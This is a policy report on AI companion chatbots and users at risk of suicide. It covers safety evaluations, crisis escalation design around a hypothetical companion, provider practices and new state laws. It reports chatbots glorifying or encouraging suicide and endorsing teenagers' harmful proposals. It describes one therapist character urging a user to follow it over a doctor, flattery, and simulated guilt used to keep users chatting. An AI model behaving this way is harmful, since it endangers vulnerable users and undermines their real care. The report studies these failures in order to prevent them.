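Companion apps have done badly in tests with simulated teenagers. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion and 10 general chatbots in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*. One researcher played a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The companions recognised that the teenager needed further help in 18 of 45 conversations (40%) and referred them to a specific resource in 5 (11%). The general chatbots recognised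 the need in 27 of 30 conversations (90%) and gave a specific referral in 22 (73%). Each chatbot had only one conversation about suicidal thoughts, so the study is much more useful for comparing the two groups than for judging any single product.

Only two of the ten bots in the "eternity" study were companions. These two endorsed the teenagers' harmful proposals in 58% of cases, compared with 25% for the bots presented as therapists.

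How often Replika replies harmfully varies greatly with the subject. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used simulated users with various vulnerabilities and found that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful overall. The rate was 62.5% in one eating-disorder scenario and 56.2% when users with post-traumatic stress talked about substance use. A detector that looks only for suicidal language would miss many of these cases.

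The largest and newest direct comparison is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI. The researchers collected 960 conversations with the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. A language model played six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, at two stages of crisis, suicidal thoughts without a plan and suicidal thoughts with one. Each conversation had 20 turns. GPT-5.4 judged whether the chatbot had recognised the danger and counted instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs, glorifying suicide or offering itself as a substitute for professional care.

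| Product | Fully recognised the danger | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| **Companion apps** | | |
| Character.AI (three characters) and Replika | 44.2–58.3% | 76.7–92.5% |
| **General chatbots** | | |
| Grok 4.3 | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.3% | 10.0% |

The companions did worse as the danger grew. Character.AI's three characters fully recognised the danger in 62–88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17–28% of conversations where the user had a plan. In 170 of the 240 companion conversations at the planning stage, the companion glorified suicide, encouraged the user towards it or gave harmful information.

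The companion apps rarely directed users to help. Liao and colleagues put the coverage of crisis referrals at 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. The companion apps often listened without judging, though, so a user could reasonably have found them kind.

The exact percentages warrant caution. The researchers chose one of Character.AI's characters, "Bully Cheerleader", because it was hostile. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, but they didn't check the judge's marks, and two disagreed with the definition of substituting for professional care. The judge may also favour GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company. These problems could easily move a score by several points, but they are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the companion apps and the best general chatbots.

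### How general chatbots respond

Some of the most alarming results for general chatbots come from tests of models that newer ones have replaced. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), a Stanford-led team tested models such as GPT-4o as therapists and found that they encouraged delusional thinking. Futurism reported that the models encouraged or facilitated suicidal thinking at least 20% of the time.

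The team later studied logs of real conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings 66.2% of the time. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help 56.4% of the time, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, these rates can't be applied to ordinary users.

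Newer models respond much better to users in crisis. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released since May 2024. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people with human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5's score on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91% with the October 2025 update.

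The improvement doesn't extend to every model. In the Singapore study, Grok 4.3 usually recognised the danger, but all its conversations at the planning stage still contained at least five harmful instances. That is hard to reconcile with Transluce's summary, even allowing for Liao and colleagues' much broader list of harms.

The better models still have difficulty when signs of danger appear in a request for help with a task. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and would sometimes help with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may urge the user to seek support and supply the requested material in the same reply. A test that only checks for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

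Recognising a crisis is also easier than responding to it usefully. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians write the user's side of 718 conversations and list what a good reply to each should contain. It tested 25 general models but no companion apps. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis but only 46.0% of those for calming it. Even when a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Most of those conversations still included some route to a human, but 5.5% included none.

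Teenagers report far more trouble than these tests suggest. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Some may have been using companion apps or older models, and some may have counted replies that a researcher would classify differently. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found that chatbots had become much better at answering direct statements from simulated young people. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which a fictional 13-year-old received harmful content 44% of the time.

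### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

A companion's safety instructions, like its character description, can lose influence as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could break down this way. Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that when Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab used teenage test accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude, performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

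Characters on companion apps can become less cautious as a conversation continues. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) held open-ended conversations with five popular therapist characters on Character.AI. The characters at first discouraged the test user from stopping antidepressants abruptly. Two of them later supported tapering off under the chatbot's supervision, and one of the two urged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's.

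These tests show that safeguards can fail late in a conversation, but not how much of the failure is due to length. *DistressBench* doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer exchanges, but clinicians wrote different scenarios for each, and nearly all the longer ones had just three user messages. Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one Gemini model. Eighteen contained a violation, most often flattery, but the testers were trying to cause one.

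Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. They took excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, gave a model each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. They then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

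The longer test could include only conversations long enough to supply the extra messages, so some of the rise may come from how those conversations differed from the rest. The new model also had to continue from another chatbot's replies, many of them harmful. With a safer model, the conversation might never have reached that point. A separate analysis that controlled for the earlier replies still found that each additional 100 messages made models about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm.

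Newer models did not do better on every measure. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of its replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, but the recent Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 5.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed closeness to the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the second test must have been much harder, and the first figure is probably a poor measure of how the models handled risk that emerged gradually.

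None of these experiments included a companion with long-term memory, or a user who had talked to the same character for a year. Most tests start with a new account and end within 20 turns, so they probably overstate how safely a companion would respond to long-term users.

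## Who should take over when a user is in danger, and how?

When a companion recognises that a user may be suicidal, most providers show a helpline number and leave the user to decide whether to call. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, compared the published policies of six large AI companies. As of early 2026, they knew of none that connected users at risk of suicide directly to a human helper or reported such cases to the police.

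A provider could do more, in steps that become more intrusive as the danger grows. This is one way to arrange them.

| Step | Trigger | Who acts | How fast | What leaves the conversation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply with a direct question | Any plausible sign | The companion | At once | Nothing | It misreads a joke, or misses the sign |
| Local helpline | The user confirms suicidal thoughts, or states them outright | The user | Seconds, plus the wait for a counsellor | Only what she tells the counsellor | She ignores it, or the line is busy |
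| Review by trained staff | A plan, stated intent or repeated signs | The provider's reviewer | Within minutes | The relevant part of the chat | Too many alerts; a stranger reads intimate messages |
| Warm handoff | The reviewer sees real danger and the user agrees | Reviewer and crisis counsellor | While she is still online | A short summary that she approves | No counsellor is free |
| Alert to a chosen contact or a parent | The reviewer confirms serious danger | The provider | Within an hour, sooner if she stops replying | Her name and the reason, but no transcript | The contact is asleep, or is part of the problem |
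| Emergency services | Immediate danger to life that nothing else can meet | Counsellor or reviewer | At once | Name, location and reason | Police frighten or hurt her, or go to the wrong address |

Each step passes more information to more people, so it should require stronger evidence than the one before. The order is flexible, though, because a user who says she is about to act needs the last step immediately.

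### The first reply

Some crisis lines use QPR, which stands for "question, persuade, refer". A helper asks directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and has a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it. Ordinary people can learn this, and Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could do the same. It's a sensible model for a companion like Wren, because she would need to ask a plain question and stay kind while the user answers, but wouldn't have to act as a therapist.

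If the answer is yes, the user needs more than a phone number. Clinicians often write a safety plan with the person, which lists her warning signs, what helps her cope, whom she can contact and how to make her surroundings safer. A companion with a memory could bring up this plan again months later, which a helpline she contacts anonymously can't do. Lantern should store the plan as a separate document, since ordinary memory software tends to lose the names and details that make it useful.

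A provider shouldn't try to predict which users will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. People also move towards and away from a crisis, sometimes within one conversation. So the companion should respond to what the user is saying now and give little weight to a reassuring risk score from last week.

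### What the main providers offer

OpenAI appears to offer the most ways to reach human help. According to its *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT shows local helplines that users can reach in one click. It can also alert a parent or a contact the user has chosen. A company called ThroughLine supplies the helplines for both ChatGPT and the chatbot Pi. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), Pi's role is to acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek support and direct them to local services.

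Replika has relied on users to ask for help. In an undated blog post, the company describes a "Get Help" button with nine options, including "I am in crisis", which brings up a warning and the number of the American suicide hotline. On Character.AI, certain phrases trigger a pop-up with the same hotline, as Futurism reported when the company introduced it. Futurism also found characters on the site that claimed expertise in suicide prevention and behaved erratically. Neither account is recent, but the Singapore study of mid-2026 found that crisis referrals were very rare on both apps.

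Meta supplies developers with a classifier that has a category for suicide and self-harm. Developers who build on its Llama models can use the classifier to block a reply or show a banner, or leave it out. A companion that runs on Llama therefore has whatever crisis response its provider decided to add.

### Do people use helplines, and do they help?

It's hard to tell whether a helpline prompt leads anyone to a counsellor. According to EMHIC's *Localized Crisis Helplines Integrated into ChatGPT and Sora*, OpenAI doesn't monitor what users tell the helpline, and the counsellors can't see users' OpenAI accounts. This protects privacy, but it means OpenAI could count clicks without knowing whether anyone got through. The user also has to explain everything again to a stranger.

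Many people may well ignore the prompt. Saltz and Leibowicz note that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and that some avoid helplines because they fear a forced stay in hospital. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* adds that some users don't want a referral because they prefer to talk to the AI.

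Healthier Colorado (2026), a campaign group, cites a national study in which more than 40% of young Americans who had asked AI for mental health advice said it had never directed them to professional or crisis help. Many of them may not have needed such help, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI fails users in emergencies.

Crisis lines are difficult to test because nobody can ethically turn callers away at random. Comparing how callers feel at the start and end of a call is easier, but it can't show how they would have felt without the call. The main reasons to show a helpline button are that it costs little and carries little risk of harm. Those reasons seem enough to justify including the button, but not to justify treating it as a complete response.

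The evidence for warm handoffs is a little more direct. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But those adolescents were moving between human providers, and most were presumably not in a suicidal crisis. A user who trusts her companion, Wren, might still refuse to talk to anyone Wren introduces. I expect a handoff to work better than giving her a phone number, because she wouldn't have to make the call herself, but providers should test this.

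Crisis services also need enough capacity to help the people referred to them. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people whom OpenAI estimated to show signs of suicidal planning each week contacted a helpline, that would be 120,000 contacts a week. Some crisis services welcome referrals. In Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon* (2026), Dwight Holton, who runs the crisis line operator Lines for Life, praised Oregon's referral requirement for turning a crisis into "a moment of intervention, of hope". But a large AI provider that sends people to these services should help pay for them, and its software should offer another line when the first is full.

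### Telling a friend or a parent

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert system for adults. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If monitoring software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact and suggests ways she could start the conversation herself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

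If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives an email, text or app notification. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* quotes the message, which says the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages the contact to check in. The contact can then learn that the user discussed suicide, but gets no transcript.

This design handles consent well. The user chooses the contact while she is well, hears about the alert before it goes out and can remove the contact at any time. But it does nothing for people who never set it up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. An hour is also a long time in an emergency. OpenAI cites evidence that social connection protects people from suicide, but this doesn't show that alerting a contact through an app helps, and its announcement gives no results for the feature.

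Parents of teenagers with linked ChatGPT accounts can already get alerts, and California law will require such alerts. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September. Providers must alert parents when their chatbots detect a threat of self-harm, and could face liability if they fail to act.

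There is a strong case for telling parents, since they are usually nearby and can stay with the child, but not when the child is afraid of them. A teenager who has just told Wren that her father hits her could be in more danger if her parents are alerted, so a reviewer needs the power to involve another trusted adult or a child protection service instead.

### Confidentiality and the police

Therapists keep patients' secrets but have a duty to break confidentiality when someone is in imminent danger. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI systems should do the same. A good therapist explains this limit before the patient confides anything, and a provider can easily do so too. The duty itself is harder to copy, because a therapist has met the patient and answers to a licensing body, while a reviewer at Lantern may have ten minutes of text from someone she knows nothing about.

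Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that software's conclusions about a user's mental state can count as protected health data in Washington and Connecticut. A provider there has to look for suicidal thoughts under one law and limit what it does with the results under privacy law. Providers should probably store these data separately, delete them soon, and never use them for advertising or to train the companion.

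Human review is expensive as well as intrusive. With the detector from the earlier calculation, Lantern would get 11,410 alerts a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,900 hours, the full working week of 48 people. With a specificity of 99.9%, there would be 2,424 alerts, enough work for about ten people. A small provider could share a review team with others, but it can't promise a quick human response until its detector is very good.

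Calling the police is the most disputed step. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report imminent threats to other people but was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Saltz and Leibowicz add that emergency intervention can be dangerous for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. If users expect an honest answer to lead to a police visit, some will stop answering honestly, and the provider will lose the signs it needs. It's not known how many companion users would do this, but people already hide suicidal thoughts from human services for the same reason.

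A policy of never calling anyone also has risks. *AB 1988* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it hadn't told the Canadian police. The case for reporting is stronger when a user endangers others than when only the user is at risk, and the flagged posts don't prove that anyone could have prevented the attack. Still, a provider with clear evidence that someone is dying can't reasonably cite that person's privacy as a reason to do nothing.

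Crisis counsellors seem the best people to make this decision in cases of self-harm. They are trained, they can talk to the user first, and hotlines already have procedures for contacting emergency services. Lantern's own staff should make the decision only when life is in immediate danger and no counsellor can reach her.

### Should the companion stop talking?

As it stood in April 2026, the bill AB 1988 would have the companion show a warning and the number of the American crisis line, 988, after a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the companion couldn't reply until a human moderator had read the statement in context and decided what to do. The provider couldn't describe this "crisis interruption pause" as a punishment or give the user a diagnosis.

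The bill aims to interrupt rumination and push the user towards a person. It also guarantees that somebody looks at the case, which a helpline banner doesn't. But the committee's analysis mentions no deadline for the moderator, so a user could be left overnight with only a notice. The 72-hour rule also works badly for people who have suicidal thoughts most days. They would lose their companion repeatedly, and could avoid this by never mentioning those thoughts again.

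Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off someone in crisis amounts to abandoning her and may itself cause harm. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* objects that lawmakers ignore the people chatbots help. It cites a Stanford study in which some Replika users reported that the app had helped them avoid suicide, but acknowledges that the data are old and self-reported. 404 Media found that other Replika users had posted screenshots of their companions encouraging suicide.

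Both can be true, and which matters more depends on how a particular companion behaves. If it glorifies suicide once the user has a plan, as Character.AI's characters often did in the Singapore tests, the app should stop the conversation and show a phone number. A companion that passes such tests should keep talking while a human is on the way, but it should drop any role-play, keep to the user's immediate safety and tell her truthfully how long the wait is. If this requires a different model, the app should label the switch.

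### What the law requires

All twelve American state laws on companion chatbots require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Tobey and colleagues note that only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation for repeated or severe signs.

| State | Duty beyond a referral | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California | Alert parents to a minor's threat of self-harm | Yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
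| Colorado, from January 2027 | Escalate repeated or severe signs | Yearly to the attorney general |
| Georgia, from July 2027 | Escalate repeated or severe signs | Yearly public count of referrals |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Intervene further if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts | Yearly public count of referrals |

A provider could argue that software alone satisfies Georgia's and Oregon's laws on escalation. Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* requires escalation procedures without defining them, and it allows "automated or human mediated responses" when the provider refers someone to help. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires "clinical best practices and expertise" to determine how the companion itself provides further intervention, so a provider there would at least have to explain why clinicians would agree that software is enough.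 Hanson reports that Connecticut's law also requires clinical best practice.

Colorado's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) doesn't oblige a provider to disclose confidential information, so its escalation duty would be hard to read as a duty to contact relatives or the police. Draft rules from August (Colorado Attorney General, 2026) would require an "evidence-based method" for measuring suicidal thoughts to have been scientifically tested, including for sensitivity and specificity. The examples include the Columbia scale and other clinical screening tools. These tools depend on a person's answers to set questions, so they are better suited to a companion that asks directly than to software that silently reads messages.

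Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that users can sue under the laws of California, Oregon and Washington. California and Oregon allow damages of at least $1,000 per violation. In Georgia, only the attorney general can enforce the statute, but the penalty is up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, and each day and each affected user counts as a separate violation.

The California Department of Public Health plans to use providers' data for policy recommendations, but the reports will show less than legislators seem to hope. A high count of referrals could come from many users in distress or from a detector that reacts to song lyrics, and a low count could mean that the detector misses people. It would be more useful to know how many users opened the helpline, how long they waited for a human and how many alerts were false.

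China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 that a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide, and that the provider contact a guardian or emergency contact. The proposal was part of a draft of the companion rules that took effect the following July. The EU's AI Act contains no such crisis-protocol duty.

### One conversation, from the first sign to the next morning

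Suppose a user called Ruth has talked to Wren for a year. When she signed up, Lantern told her that trained staff might read part of a conversation if she seemed to be in danger. She named her friend Dan as a contact and chose to add her address for emergencies.

At 11.10 one evening, Ruth writes that everyone would find life easier without her. She hasn't mentioned suicide, but feeling like a burden is a known warning sign. Wren replies that this sounds very painful and asks whether she is thinking of killing herself. Ruth answers that she sometimes does, though not tonight. Wren thanks her for saying so and shows a button for a local helpline she can text, but doesn't yet share anything outside the conversation.

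Ruth doesn't want to use the crisis line because she's afraid the counsellor will send the police. Wren explains that crisis lines sometimes call emergency services when they believe a life is in immediate danger, and that Ruth can ask about this before she says anything else. Together they write a short safety plan, with Dan's number at the top.

At 11.40, Ruth writes that she has changed her mind and means to act tonight. The detector raises an alert. Wren tells her that a member of Lantern's staff is joining and will see the last half hour of messages, but not the rest of the year's messages. Wren keeps talking to her in short, plain sentences, shows the emergency number and asks whether she can go and sit with someone.

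The reviewer arrives four minutes later, sees that this isn't fiction and introduces herself by name. She asks whether Ruth would talk to a crisis counsellor in the same window, and Ruth agrees. The reviewer shows her a two-sentence summary, and Ruth deletes the part about her job before it goes to the counsellor. When the counsellor joins, Wren stops replying.

Just after midnight, Ruth stops responding. The counsellor tries twice to reach her and then asks Lantern to alert Dan. He gets an alert on his phone that Ruth may be in serious danger, with a request to call her now. He gets through, drives over and stays the night. If he hadn't reached her within a few minutes, the counsellor would have given emergency services her name and address and asked for a medical team, with police only if there was no other way to get to her.

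In the morning, the app shows Ruth who read her messages and what Dan received. Wren asks how she is and whether she wants to change the plan. Ruth replaces Dan's number at the top with her sister's.

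## Which users need extra protection, and what form should it take?

Some people are already vulnerable when they sign up for a companion app, such as a widower three weeks after his wife's funeral, a 13-year-old or someone in a manic episode. Others are well when they sign up and become vulnerable through using the product. A woman with plenty of friends might find after eight months with Wren that she is sleeping badly, turning down invitations and buying embers she can't afford.

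To protect people because of their age, illness or grief, Lantern has to identify them, either by asking for private facts or by inferring them. It can reduce the dependence its product creates by changing the product, without knowing anything about the user. Many people need both kinds of protection, since someone who is ill or alone has more reason to rely on Wren and fewer friends to notice if that reliance becomes harmful.

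### Do companions make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports mixed results from a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent.

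People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had. But participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how anyone would have fared without one. People with a stronger tendency towards emotional attachment tended to end up lonelier, which suggests that users' existing traits matter too.

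Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the AI's manner more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In randomised trials with 3,532 participants, they adjusted a model's activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. After a month, participants showed signs of still wanting the AI, but using it had not discernibly benefited their psychosocial health. If companion AIs work the same way, a provider that tunes for appeal will increase users' attachment without improving their psychosocial health.

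De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week of use. This is compatible with the month-long result, because a conversation can make someone less lonely for an evening without reducing their loneliness in the long run. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for fourteen days, but few of them had been using one for company. None of these trials provides much evidence about children or people who are seriously ill.

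### What teenagers describe

To study teenagers, Namvarpour and colleagues screened 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities. They used a language model to identify writers who were probably aged 13 to 17 from details such as mentions of exams and parents. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, and it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The study did not verify the writers' ages.

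The final set contained 3,930 posts. Of these, 1,730 described problems such as guilt, stigma, neglected schoolwork or loss of control, and 1,553 described comfort from something that was always available. Many posts could count towards both totals. The search favoured posts about attachment and distress, so the totals don't show how common either experience is among teenagers.

The individual accounts are more informative. One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. But one practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt, and another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people.

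Some of the harm came from behaviour that providers could remove without losing these benefits. For example, a character can help a user rehearse a difficult conversation without acting upset about the user's absence.

### Protections inside the product

Limits on simulated distress directly address the kind of guilt the Reddit writer described. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete an account. Connecticut and Georgia have similar rules. The farewell experiments give these rules some support, since needy replies kept adults chatting for longer.

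Colorado prohibits giving minors points or rewards to encourage engagement. Georgia's statute also requires measures against "variable or unpredictable rewards", which keep people checking because the next message might bring one. Rules like these could apply to the relationship levels and daily currency that the Dublin researchers found, although a provider might argue that a level only records progress.

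Break reminders are a weaker protection. California requires providers to suggest a break to known minors every three hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). A teenager who talks to a companion from 10 p.m. to 12:30 a.m. every school night would never see one. A reminder based on the time of night, or on how many nights in a row he had stayed up, would address late-night use better.

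A time limit would at least stop him, but the MIT and OpenAI trial doesn't show that cutting hours would make heavy users less lonely. ITIF opposes legislated time limits and would let parents set them instead. It cites a bill in Congress, the CHATBOT Act, that would let parents set limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Georgia's law goes further than most parental controls by requiring a tool that lets a minor or a parent disable or restrict "relationship-simulation features".

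Parental tools only help if they work and the parent is on the child's side. In August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter teen mode for ChatGPT, in which it tries to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, 2026). Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections failed and some got worse. More than a dozen new parent-linked accounts received no alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Parents who trust such alerts may watch their children less closely than they would without them.

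A parent with full access to the chats could be a threat to a teenager who is exploring their gender in private. Parental controls that set hours and switch off features without showing what the child wrote avoid most of that problem.

### How five state laws compare

| State | When the rules for minors apply | What the provider must do | Age checks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Until the provider has checked that the user is an adult | Withhold twelve categories of feature | Before offering any of those features | January 2027 |
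| Washington | The provider knows the user is a minor, or aims the product at minors | Take reasonable measures against sexual content and eight manipulative techniques | No general duty | January 2027 |
| Connecticut | The provider knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is a minor | Take measures that meet industry standards against a longer list of harms | No general duty | January 2027 |
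| Colorado | The provider knows the user is a minor | Withhold rewards; take feasible measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence | Estimate the age of account holders and other users | January 2027 |
| Georgia | The provider knows or should have known; some rules also cover products aimed at minors | Take reasonable measures against a similar list to Washington's | Only before sexually explicit features | July 2027 |

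New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is by far the strictest. Four of the twelve categories in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) cover things few people would defend: promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; sexually explicit material; and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails.

The other eight restrict the chatbot's relationship with the user. The chatbot may not suggest that it's human, alive or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or raise the user's feelings unprompted. It may not use health or personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The last two categories cover deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature and any similar feature that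 the attorney general adds. A chatbot that followed all these rules could still help a teenager with subjects like chemistry but could hardly serve as a companion.

The memory rule could make some children less safe. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a peanut bar. The rule may bar the chatbot from using its memory of the allergy to warn the child. On its face, the rule would also prevent ChatGPT from using its notes about earlier signs of suicidal thinking, or Wren from bringing up a safety plan that she and a teenager wrote last month. The attorney general should make an exception for safety if the statute allows one, and legislators should add one if it doesn't.

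The law covers general chatbots as well as companion apps. It exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't respond on other subjects, so an algebra tutor that also chats about school would be covered. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law raises free-speech concerns and could force companies to restrict homework help. CCIA's *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026) called Georgia's narrower definition open-ended, although that definition covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue.

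Providers also have reason to worry about single mistakes. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and the definition covers a feature that produces a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. A chatbot that flatters a child once in every 100,000 replies will do so ten times in a million. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law left open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Washington and Georgia instead require "reasonable measures", a standard that is fairer to providers that test carefully but harder to enforce.

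Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent certain harmful interactions between AI companions and minors. This is milder than some lawyers have suggested. Tobey and colleagues describe the law as forbidding a companion for minors if the provider could foresee that it "is capable of" such interactions. That test would come close to a ban, because nearly any language model is capable of them under enough pressure, but the act's companion provisions don't contain it. They also cover only systems that can sustain a relationship across interactions, a narrower group than Tobey and colleagues indicate.

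That gives the industry considerable influence over what the law demands, since few agreed standards exist. The Act also restricts manipulative techniques only if they are "intended to extend interaction". If Wren begs a teenager to stay because the model learned to do so from romantic fiction, Lantern could say that nobody intended it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* adds that the Act doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence", so providers will have to guess at what point fondness becomes a violation.

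### How a provider can tell who is a child

Washington's rule applies only if the provider knows a user is a minor, which gives providers a reason not to find out. Connecticut and Georgia reduce this problem by also covering cases where the provider had reason to believe or should have known that a user was a minor, so it can't ignore a user who repeatedly mentions being in ninth grade. Colorado and New York require providers to try to find out whether users are minors.

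Age assurance can mean asking users their age, estimating it from their behaviour or face, or checking an identity document. New York accepts a user's word only when they claim to be a minor. Providers must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. An outside company could keep the user anonymous by checking a passport and telling Lantern only that the user is over 18.

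Colorado's proposed rules are similar in some ways. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they would require providers to rely on more than a user's stated age, forbid government documents as the only method of checking age, and make providers reconsider when new signs point to a different age. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) says the aim is accuracy with some flexibility, because the technology is changing quickly.

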